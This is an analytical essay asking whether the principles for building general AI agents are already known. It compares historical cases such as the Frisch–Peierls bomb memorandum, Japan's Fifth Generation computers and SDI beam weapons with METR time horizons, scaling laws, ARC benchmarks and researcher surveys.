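On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion on turning one element into another (A. F., 1933, *Atomic Transmutation*, Nature). According to a press cable in the Ashburton Guardian (*Splitting the Atom*, 1933), he said experiments had shown that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine". In the reactions he knew, nearly all the particles that physicists fired at a target missed the nuclei, so an experiment used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about those reactions, but in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found a different one, fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus.

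Fifteen months later, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, calculated how much uranium a bomb would need. Each fission releases energy and, on their figures, an average of 2.3 new neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface first. The critical radius is the size at which the neutrons gained just balance those lost. For pure uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, they found

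critical radius = 0.8 × mean free path = 0.8 × 2.6 cm ≈ 2.1 cm

The mean free path is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. At the density they assumed, a sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams. A second formula gave the energy released before the exploding metal flew apart:

*E* = 0.2 × *M* × (*r*²/*τ*²) × (√(*r*/*r*₀) − 1)

Here *M* is the mass of uranium, *r* its radius, *r*₀ the critical radius and *τ* the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. At the critical radius the last bracket is zero, so there is no explosion. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

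Frisch and Peierls used poor inputs. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) points out that they ignored the known scattering of neutrons and assumed that fission was twenty times as likely as measurements then suggested. The real critical mass of a bare sphere is roughly 50 kilograms, some 80 times their figure of 600 grams. Still, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound", and the conclusion survives the error. They had estimated that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, a critical mass would take 500 days to produce instead of six, which is slow but not hopeless.

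The theory was good because every important unknown in it was a number that someone could measure. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Peierls had published the general formula in 1939 without putting any numbers in, because physicists knew the inputs only roughly. The practical problems also had known kinds of solution. In a less technical companion paper, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Frisch and Peierls called the difficulties of separating uranium "by no means insuperable", but admitted they couldn't estimate the cost reliably. The Manhattan Project relied mainly on separation methods other than the one they proposed. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, a little over five years after the memorandum.

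Rutherford's case should make sceptics about AI uncomfortable, because the principles for building an atomic bomb really were missing in 1933, yet the bomb was built less than 12 years later.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government launched a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers intelligent enough to help run the economy. The project's researchers thought they knew the principle for building them, which was logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) describes the technical goal as running logic programs on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young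 engineers.

The FGCS engineers built working machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that a single logical framework could guide the design of both hardware and software, and for the enormous gains from parallel processing. But the project didn't produce intelligent computers. The main difficulty turned out to be supplying the machines with knowledge, rather than drawing conclusions from it quickly, because most of what people know about everyday life is very hard to write down as rules. Nobody had a theory relating inferences per second to intelligence, so the project could meet its engineering targets without achieving its purpose.

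The specialists' agreement did not help show whether the principles were known, because they had all built their careers on the same method. Shapiro (1992), himself a logic programmer, attended the workshop that evaluated the project and described the "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise it and ask for an extension. As far as he knew, they hadn't coordinated their speeches, but he found a "remarkable uniformity of opinion".

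### Beam weapons that nobody could yet judge

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a system that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Physicists disagreed about whether lasers and particle beams, two of the candidates, could work, so the American Physical Society set up a study group of 17 people from universities, companies and military laboratories. In the group's report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987), Bloembergen, Patel and colleagues concluded that nobody knew enough to say whether such weapons could work. They estimated that an informed decision would require "a decade or more of intensive research."

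They reached this view by calculating what each device had to deliver and comparing it with what laboratories had achieved. The best chemical lasers produced a little over 200 kilowatts with an acceptable beam, and even the least demanding use needed at least a hundred times as much. Excimer lasers, which emit ultraviolet pulses, managed about 10 kilojoules per pulse and needed 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much. Free-electron lasers also fell short in scale, and some of the physical effects that designers were counting on existed only in theory. All the parts also had to improve together, while the other side could build decoys or attack the weapons.

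The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* reports that the only technical challenge came from Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, two scientists who worked on missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* objected that the panel hadn't substantiated its estimate of a decade. The objection was reasonable, even though the think tank was defending the programme. The panel could work out the gaps in power from physics, but it had to judge how long closing them would take, and it had little to base that judgement on because it had no experience of building such weapons. No country has since fielded a beam defence of this kind.

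### Four tests

These cases suggest four things to look for: a smaller version that already works, a quantitative theory linking inputs to the desired result, a complete list of remaining problems with a known kind of solution for each, and agreement among teams that are really independent.

| Test | Atomic bomb, 1940 | Intelligent computers, 1982 | Beam defences, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working smaller version | No | Only in narrow fields | Laboratory lasers, far too weak |
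| Theory linking inputs to the result | Yes, with poor numbers | No | For the power needed, not for the whole system |
| Complete list of problems, with known kinds of solution | Nearly | No | A long list, with several solutions unknown |
| Agreement among independent teams | In part | Only within one school | Mostly, that nobody could yet tell |

Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and none of the tests is strictly necessary. A smaller atomic bomb was impossible, because a lump below the critical mass doesn't explode. Independent agreement was also incomplete. According to *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), physicists made at least seven attempts to calculate critical radii in those years, but Werner Heisenberg, in Germany, apparently didn't do the calculation for a bomb until August 1945. People have also built things without a theory. Thomas Newcomen's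 steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. A builder with a working engine can improve it by trial and error, which is much closer to how AI companies work than what Frisch and Peierls did.

### The smaller version: agents that work for a week

AI agents pass the test of a working smaller version better than anything in the table. METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, because no single test was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. The easiest set takes people between one and 30 seconds per task, and the hardest takes them about eight hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation.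 METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *k* is 0.6 it is only a tenth.

Most of the readings below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Mythos reading comes from METR's tracker, and the last one comes from Faisal's report on METR's November update.

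| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, if this too is a 50% figure |

The range for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and Opus had solved some of the hardest ones. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had then. Newsroom America reports that the November update added much longer tasks, which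 should help, though the human times for them are estimates. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

People also disagree about the pace. METR's original paper estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for that came from only six models. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on new tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months from recent models and sketched a scenario in which it returned to seven months by the end of 2026. That slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

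A single noisy measurement can produce much of this disagreement. Opus 4.6 was released 35 months after GPT-4. If Opus's true time horizon was five hours, horizons doubled every 5.6 months over that period, and if it was 66 hours, they doubled every 3.5 months.

The exact pace matters little for a claim about ten years, though. A time horizon of a working week (40 hours) has to double 5.6 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours). That takes about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and a little over three years if each takes seven months. The doubling time would have to stretch to 21 months for a year-long horizon to arrive after November 2036. So the time horizons support the ten-year claim if the trend doesn't stop and the tasks resemble the work a general agent would do.

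A design that works at a small scale may not work at a larger one, as beam weapons show. A 200-kilowatt laser was a working smaller version of a 20-megawatt one, but the panel noted that its design would run into trouble at higher power. Similarly, an agent that can finish a week of programming is a smaller version of one that can run a department for a year only if no new problems arise between those two scales.

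### From prediction error to finished work

The nearest thing AI has to the Frisch–Peierls formula is the scaling law, a measured regularity that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 in this form:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and *B* set how much error comes from a finite model and finite data, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly each part shrinks.

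DeepMind's values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Other researchers have disputed the exact numbers, but they will do for an illustration. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text gets

*L* = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers *L* to about 1.81. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the right next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

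This is a quantitative theory in the sense that developers can use it to plan a training run before paying for it. But Frisch and Peierls calculated what they wanted to know, the size of the explosion, whereas this equation predicts how well a model predicts the next token. Nobody wants a 16% probability on the next token for its own sake, and the equation doesn't show whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can do an accountant's job. It also covers only the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that much of the recent progress depends on. Getting from *L* to a general agent requires further inferences, which become progressively weaker.

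Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number, which is 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would mean 3.4 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's latest figure. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants a theory. However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same extra heat. If he is right, a straight line on the index can't show that AI is improving steadily.

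The link from time horizons to real work is the weakest. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Horizons inferred from the index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A gap of 33 times is only five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, so it wouldn't matter much if it stayed constant. But Naam says it is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

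Progress looks faster in OpenAI's own figures at lower success rates. Its agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of real work tasks they could complete roughly a quarter to a third of the time more than doubled in seven months. Both results can be true if agents are quickly learning to finish hard tasks sometimes but are becoming dependable more slowly.

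METR has also tried to link spending directly to results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed took human contestants about $2,500 worth of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that the models were more cost-effective than people only up to some budget between zero and $3,300. These figures are uncertain and cover only one contest, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The method is still useful because it separates the two conditions in the ten-year claim. If spending more on the same agent keeps producing results, the missing condition is money, but if the results level off, something else is missing.

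### The list of problems, and who agrees on it

Frisch and Peierls could list nearly all the obstacles to building a bomb. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's own list of its agents' weaknesses includes research judgement, planning experiments, software quality and the reliability of results. Each item describes bad work, and none is a problem with a known kind of solution. The standard remedy is more reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell success from failure. That is hard to provide when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. METR's November update included a task of this kind, scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

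METR's report on Anthropic comes closer to the list of obstacles one would want. Its researchers looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that their understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work and that they aren't confident in the conclusion. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis. The analysis is still some evidence about the next year, but not about the next ten. It also covers only "well-specified tasks", which excludes most of what OpenAI's agents do badly.

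OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies have all built capable agents by similar methods, so the methods clearly don't depend on one team's luck or on a faked result. The Fifth Generation project never had this much independent confirmation. But on whether the same methods will be enough to build general agents, the companies are about as independent as Shapiro's logic programmers, because they hire each other's staff and have invested in the same approach. Researchers with other approaches, such as LeCun, mostly disagree that these methods will be enough.

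### When does a method count as new?

Even if general agents arrive by 2036, people may be unable to agree on whether the principles were known in 2026. Reasoning models, for example, can still be classed as either a refinement or a discovery. Developers trained these models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and OpenAI had already used a version of it for ChatGPT, but hardly anyone outside a few companies knew beforehand how well this training would work.

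Measurements of AI progress don't settle whether the principles are known. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of progress. For three of them, the best fit was two separate lines, with reasoning models showing a sudden jump and then improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The report also says that the split isn't clean, because developers made several changes in the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning, let models produce reasoning before answering, and spent more computation on each answer. So even with hindsight, nobody can say which change was the new principle, if there was one.

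The same difficulty arises in physics. Scientists discovered fission by continuing a known experiment and adding careful chemistry, even though fission looks like a clear case of a new principle. Enrico Fermi had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934 and had already split nuclei without realising it. A physicist in 1934 who said known methods would lead to atomic energy would have been right in a way, although he couldn't have explained how.

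If people would say the winning method was known whether or not it needed a new idea, their saying so afterwards is not evidence that it was known. Similarly, the agreement of Goldman's devoted followers is not evidence, because they would agree with their leader whatever he said. Christiano's "prosaic AGI" has a milder form of the problem, since it depends on what counts as fundamentally new.

Anthropic's recent acceleration shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether the principles are known. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, which suggests that better methods did, or at least better use of data and staff. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Outsiders would have to see the methods to know whether they were refinements or new ideas.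 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A proponent who wants the claim to be testable would have to fix several things beforehand. He'd need a dated list of the methods that count as known, with some rule for borderline cases, such as letting a named panel decide whether a later technique was already on the list. He'd also need a limit on resources, a result and a deadline, and he should say what would change his mind before the deadline. For example:

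*By the end of 2030, using only methods described in print by December 2026 and at most a thousand times the computation of today's largest training run, a developer will build an agent that completes 80% of week-long assignments from 50 ordinary office occupations, as judged by experienced people in those jobs who don't know who did the work. If two successive tenfold increases in computation bring no clear gain on such assignments, I will accept that something is missing.*

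The numbers are illustrative, and a proponent might reasonably choose easier or harder ones. Blind judges matter because automatic marking would bring back the bias towards checkable tasks. Most company leaders would not accept limiting the methods to published ones, since they say their best methods are secret. They could instead give a dated, sealed list to an outside evaluator such as METR, which could open it once the agent exists and check whether it included the methods that worked.

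## What do researchers say is still missing from AI agents?

In two recent surveys, most of the AI researchers surveyed doubted that today's methods are enough to reach AGI. This appears to contradict the premise that the principles are already known. But respondents could understand "today's methods" in different ways, and in the newer survey at least a third of those who think AGI needs a breakthrough also seem to expect AGI within five years.

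### Two surveys on current methods

The larger survey was part of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was between these two figures, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

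The ambiguity of "current approaches" is a bigger problem than the sample. The phrase could mean the same kind of model with more parameters and more text, or everything developers were already trying, including reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning. AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Those models improved by more than size, so a respondent who answered "unlikely" with the narrow meaning in mind could later feel vindicated, while one who had the broad meaning in mind should count them as evidence against his answer. The question also gave no deadline.

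AAAI's question about reasoning is just as hard to score. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic like those used in Japan's Fifth Generation project. When an agent proves a theorem in Lean today, a neural network writes the proof and a symbolic program checks it. Nobody can say what percentage of the result is symbolic, because a defender of symbolic AI can point to the checker and a defender of neural networks can reply that the network did the hard part.

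The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked something closer to the ten-year claim. Playtech reports that 52.4% of its 103 respondents thought AGI would take a fundamental discovery, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. With so few respondents, the 52.4% could be off by about ten points, so even "majority" is uncertain. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary was 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

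In the same poll, 23 people said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to achieve it, so at least three people gave inconsistent answers.

The overlap between methods and dates is more informative. Another 45 respondents expected AGI within five years, and 54 said it needs a fundamental discovery. Suppose that none of the 23 who think AGI exists were among those 54. Then all 54 come from the remaining 80 respondents, as do the 45, and at least

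54 + 45 − 80 = 19

people hold both views. They think the premise of the ten-year claim is false and its date too cautious.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, whose 2016 panel was very doubtful about machines with long-term goals, has a new report. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's main findings that increasing data and computation drove the chief advances of the past five years. This approach is now running into limits on both, which has shifted the frontier towards reasoning and more computation per answer. If so, the AAAI respondents who had pure scaling in mind were largely right about it, even though progress continued.

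### From "dead end" to "one or two more breakthroughs"

Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs a goal and must learn from what happens when it acts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was less dismissive when he spoke to Patel a month later. He thought agents would need about a decade to work like an employee or an intern, because they couldn't remember what people told them, were bad at operating computers and weren't intelligent enough. He considered these problems difficult but solvable.

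That November, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival, told Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise dramatically worse than people, so a model can excel at competition problems and still go back and forth between the same two bugs in a simple program. Even so, he expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

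LeCun's view is closer to Sutton's. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the field won't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models, and in September 2026 he was still calling them "not a viable path" to it. Almost everyone named here could accept the first claim, because it rules out only scaling by itself. Far fewer accept the second, which implies that adding memory, tools and reinforcement learning to a language model won't be enough either.

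Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the field "maybe" needs "one or two more breakthroughs" to reach AGI (Fortune, 2026). The missing abilities he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. By AGI he means a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. An agent that only had to do most office work competently might need fewer breakthroughs, or none.

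Altman has also bet that there is "another new architecture to find", as quoted in Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman expected it to improve on the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Marcus calls this a significant retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

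The quotation doesn't support Marcus's title, though, because Altman can think that a better architecture exists without thinking that AGI requires it. ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* reports him saying that OpenAI could have an AGI-level system in-house by the end of 2026, which suggests he doesn't think a new architecture has to come first. Still, someone who expects a discovery as important as the transformer can't also think that only engineering remains to be done in AI.

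How much delay would a missing breakthrough cause? One crude way to estimate it is to treat the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 as breakthroughs of the right size, which gives one every seven years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − e^(−10/7) ≈ 76%

and the chance of at least two is about 42%. Two events are a very poor basis for a rate, and the next breakthrough may not fill the gap that matters. But the calculation shows why someone can agree with Hassabis and still think AGI by 2036 quite likely.

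### Memory and learning on the job

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. After that, anything an agent learns while working has to fit into its context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second would fill a million-token window in less than six hours.

Agents can nevertheless work for days, because the software around the model summarises earlier work when the context window fills up and lets the agent keep notes in files. How well this works depends on the summaries, which may leave out a detail that seemed unimportant at the time but matters days later.

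GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games on the same day, which shows how much such software can matter. The lower score comes from a standard set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare every company's models. For the higher score, Astra used an adapter with features that OpenAI designed for managing context. Each move is a separate request to the model, and with the adapter Astra doesn't have to reconstruct what it has already worked out every time.

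The model was the same both times, so on this test a large part of the apparent gap came from the software around it. That supports the view that engineering will be enough. But the lower score may be a better measure of how well the model learns, because OpenAI knows its own model's weaknesses and can build software around them. Keeping track of one's reasoning through a game is also much easier than remembering a year of work at a company.

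Notes also don't give an agent the skill that comes with practice. After six months in a job, a person works faster and notices things she couldn't put into a handover document. To give an agent something similar, developers would probably have to keep updating its parameters while it works, but neural networks trained on new material tend to lose some of what they learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Instead, developers release a new model every few months. The new model has more knowledge, but it hasn't learned any particular customer's business.

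Dario Amodei doubts that the lack of continual learning will delay progress for long. He told Patel in February 2026 that broad training and long contexts might provide most of the value without it, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two anyway. Nine months later, agents can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, which supports his first claim. The second is harder to assess because most benchmarks start each task with nothing carried over from earlier ones, so a model could top all of them without getting better at a job by doing it.

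### Learning from a few examples

Language models learn very inefficiently for the amount of text they use. A child hears perhaps 100 million words before her teens, while the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier to illustrate scaling laws trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much. Larger models use even more text.

AI agents learn much better within a conversation. A model that sees three examples of an unfamiliar format can usually produce a fourth, without any change to its parameters. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure this kind of quick learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The second version, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, and the third,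 from March 2026, replaces the grids with games.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (best model, spring 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Models took about five years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version of the benchmark. On the third version, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months.

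ARC Prize also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears twice in the table, on the third version when it launched. The model scored 0.37% on games that people can solve. If a high score on the grids had meant that the model could learn new rules in general, it should have scored higher on the games. Later models may have acquired a broader ability, or their developers may have trained them on many similar games, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

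### Reliability over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability *p* and can't repair an error, its chance of completing *n* steps is

P(success) = *p*^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. But if it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and its chance of success rises to about 90%. Agents that get better at catching errors can therefore finish longer tasks even if they make as many errors as before, which may partly explain why time horizons have grown so quickly.

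AI agents' latest scores on tests of everyday work are mostly between 60% and 75%. The OSWorld figures come from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), and the rest come from VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, which also draws on Stanford HAI's research.

| Test | What the agent does | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Operates ordinary computer programs | About 5% (2024) | 66.3% (2025) |
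| WebArena | Completes tasks on realistic websites | 15% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) |
| GAIA | Handles requests to a general assistant | About 20% | 74.5% |
| τ-bench | Talks to users and calls outside tools | – | 62.9% to 70.2% |

People score only 72.35% on OSWorld. Agents were already near that level in 2025, and Epoch AI's figure for the end of that year, 72.6%, matches it. Karpathy's complaint about computer use is therefore out of date, at least for short tasks. The τ-bench results are less encouraging, because agents fail in three cases out of ten, and a company would not accept that failure rate from an agent dealing with its customers. The top models in that row, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old, and today's would presumably do better.

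An agent's work may pass automatic tests and still not be good enough to use. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) gives 96% as the current score on SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests check agents' software fixes. It adds that when METR asked the people who maintain such software to review fixes that had passed, they would have rejected about half. A fix can pass every test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover. The reviewed fixes may not have come from the models that now score 96%, so the rejection rate can't be applied directly to that score. On this evidence, though, passing the tests was easier than writing a fix that maintainers would accept.

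In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar result for research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

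Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Both models are also behind the current best. Yet METR's staff reached a similar verdict in November on evaluations that newer models had designed. In both cases the agents could carry out the work but lacked a sense of which work was worth doing or when a finding was convincing. Neither Hassabis nor Karpathy named this gap explicitly, though they may have meant "intelligence" and "planning" to include it.

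### The physical world

AAAI's chapter on embodied AI (AI with a body) argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share. According to the chapter, an agent in the real world needs this common sense and can get it only by interacting with the world, because watching video doesn't teach it how to act. Robots now practise over very large numbers of trials, in simulation and in real rooms, and researchers are adapting language models to write plans for them.

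This looks too strong as a claim about what text can teach. LeCun's example of an object on a moving table involved this kind of knowledge, and chatbots had learned it by 2023. The claim is more plausible when applied to action, since no robot yet has anything like an adult's general competence with unfamiliar objects. The chapter is fairly optimistic; it sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots with human-level performance and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

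This gap matters less than the others for the ten-year claim, because a general agent only has to do intellectual work. It could still cause trouble in jobs that combine intellectual and physical work. An agent planning a kitchen renovation has to know that a fridge door needs room to open, and it can't inspect the kitchen itself if nobody wrote that down.

### Falling barriers or better test-taking?

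People who think current methods are enough can point to many barriers that AI has overcome since early 2025. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, said around then that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks", according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. That July, an AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. The AAAI chapter on agents, written in late 2024, said the field had not fully achieved its thirty-year-old aim of building robust groups of agents capable of complex coordination and long-term reasoning. Long-term planning also came first in the AAAI panel's list of shortcomings, as summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI's agents have since worked together for days on the Navier–Stokes problem. In each case, developers used reinforcement learning, more computation and better software around the model, methods that sceptics had expected to fall short.

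Stanford HAI (2026) finds that models now take only months to master tests that the test designers expected to stay difficult for years. An optimist would say that if a sceptic has named several barriers and models have overcome most of them, the sceptic should expect models to overcome the next one too.

Sceptics reasonably answer that a test stops measuring an ability once developers start aiming for a high score on it. Their best evidence is Gemini's 98% on one ARC test and 0.37% on another, along with the software fixes that passed the tests but would have failed review. On this view, developers have learned to pass each test after it appears, while the underlying ability to cope with something new has grown much more slowly.

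Optimists and sceptics both expect scores on existing tests to rise quickly, so a further rise is little evidence of who is right. They should disagree about the first score on a new test, before anyone can train for it. If the ability is real, each new test should start higher than the last. The best models instead started below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 and at around 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, but this comparison is unfair to the optimists. ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard, so first scores will be near zero however much models improve. A better comparison would use tasks chosen without looking at what models can do, such as a random sample of last month's work at an ordinary company. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this by using questions that researchers were already working on, and the sceptics did better there.

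Hassabis considers proving a conjecture much easier than coming up with an important new one, and counts only the second as a sign of human-level intelligence. Most of the results in VentureBeat's list of what AI helped to produce in ten days of November 2026 are proofs of statements that people had already made. The list also includes a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity and a proposed new definition of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Either would meet Hassabis's harder test if physicists came to think that it was right and that its main idea wasn't a person's. That could take a long time to settle, because a proposed theory of gravity is much harder to check than a proof.

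## Are the money, computing power and electricity sufficient?

The ten-year claim assumes adequate money and computing power, but the people who make it rarely say how much would be adequate. American fusion researchers did say, 50 years ago. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and they hoped to hold the hot fuel in place with magnets. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US government's energy research agency, gave a date for a demonstration power station at each of five levels of funding:

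| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Basic research only | Possibly never | – |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
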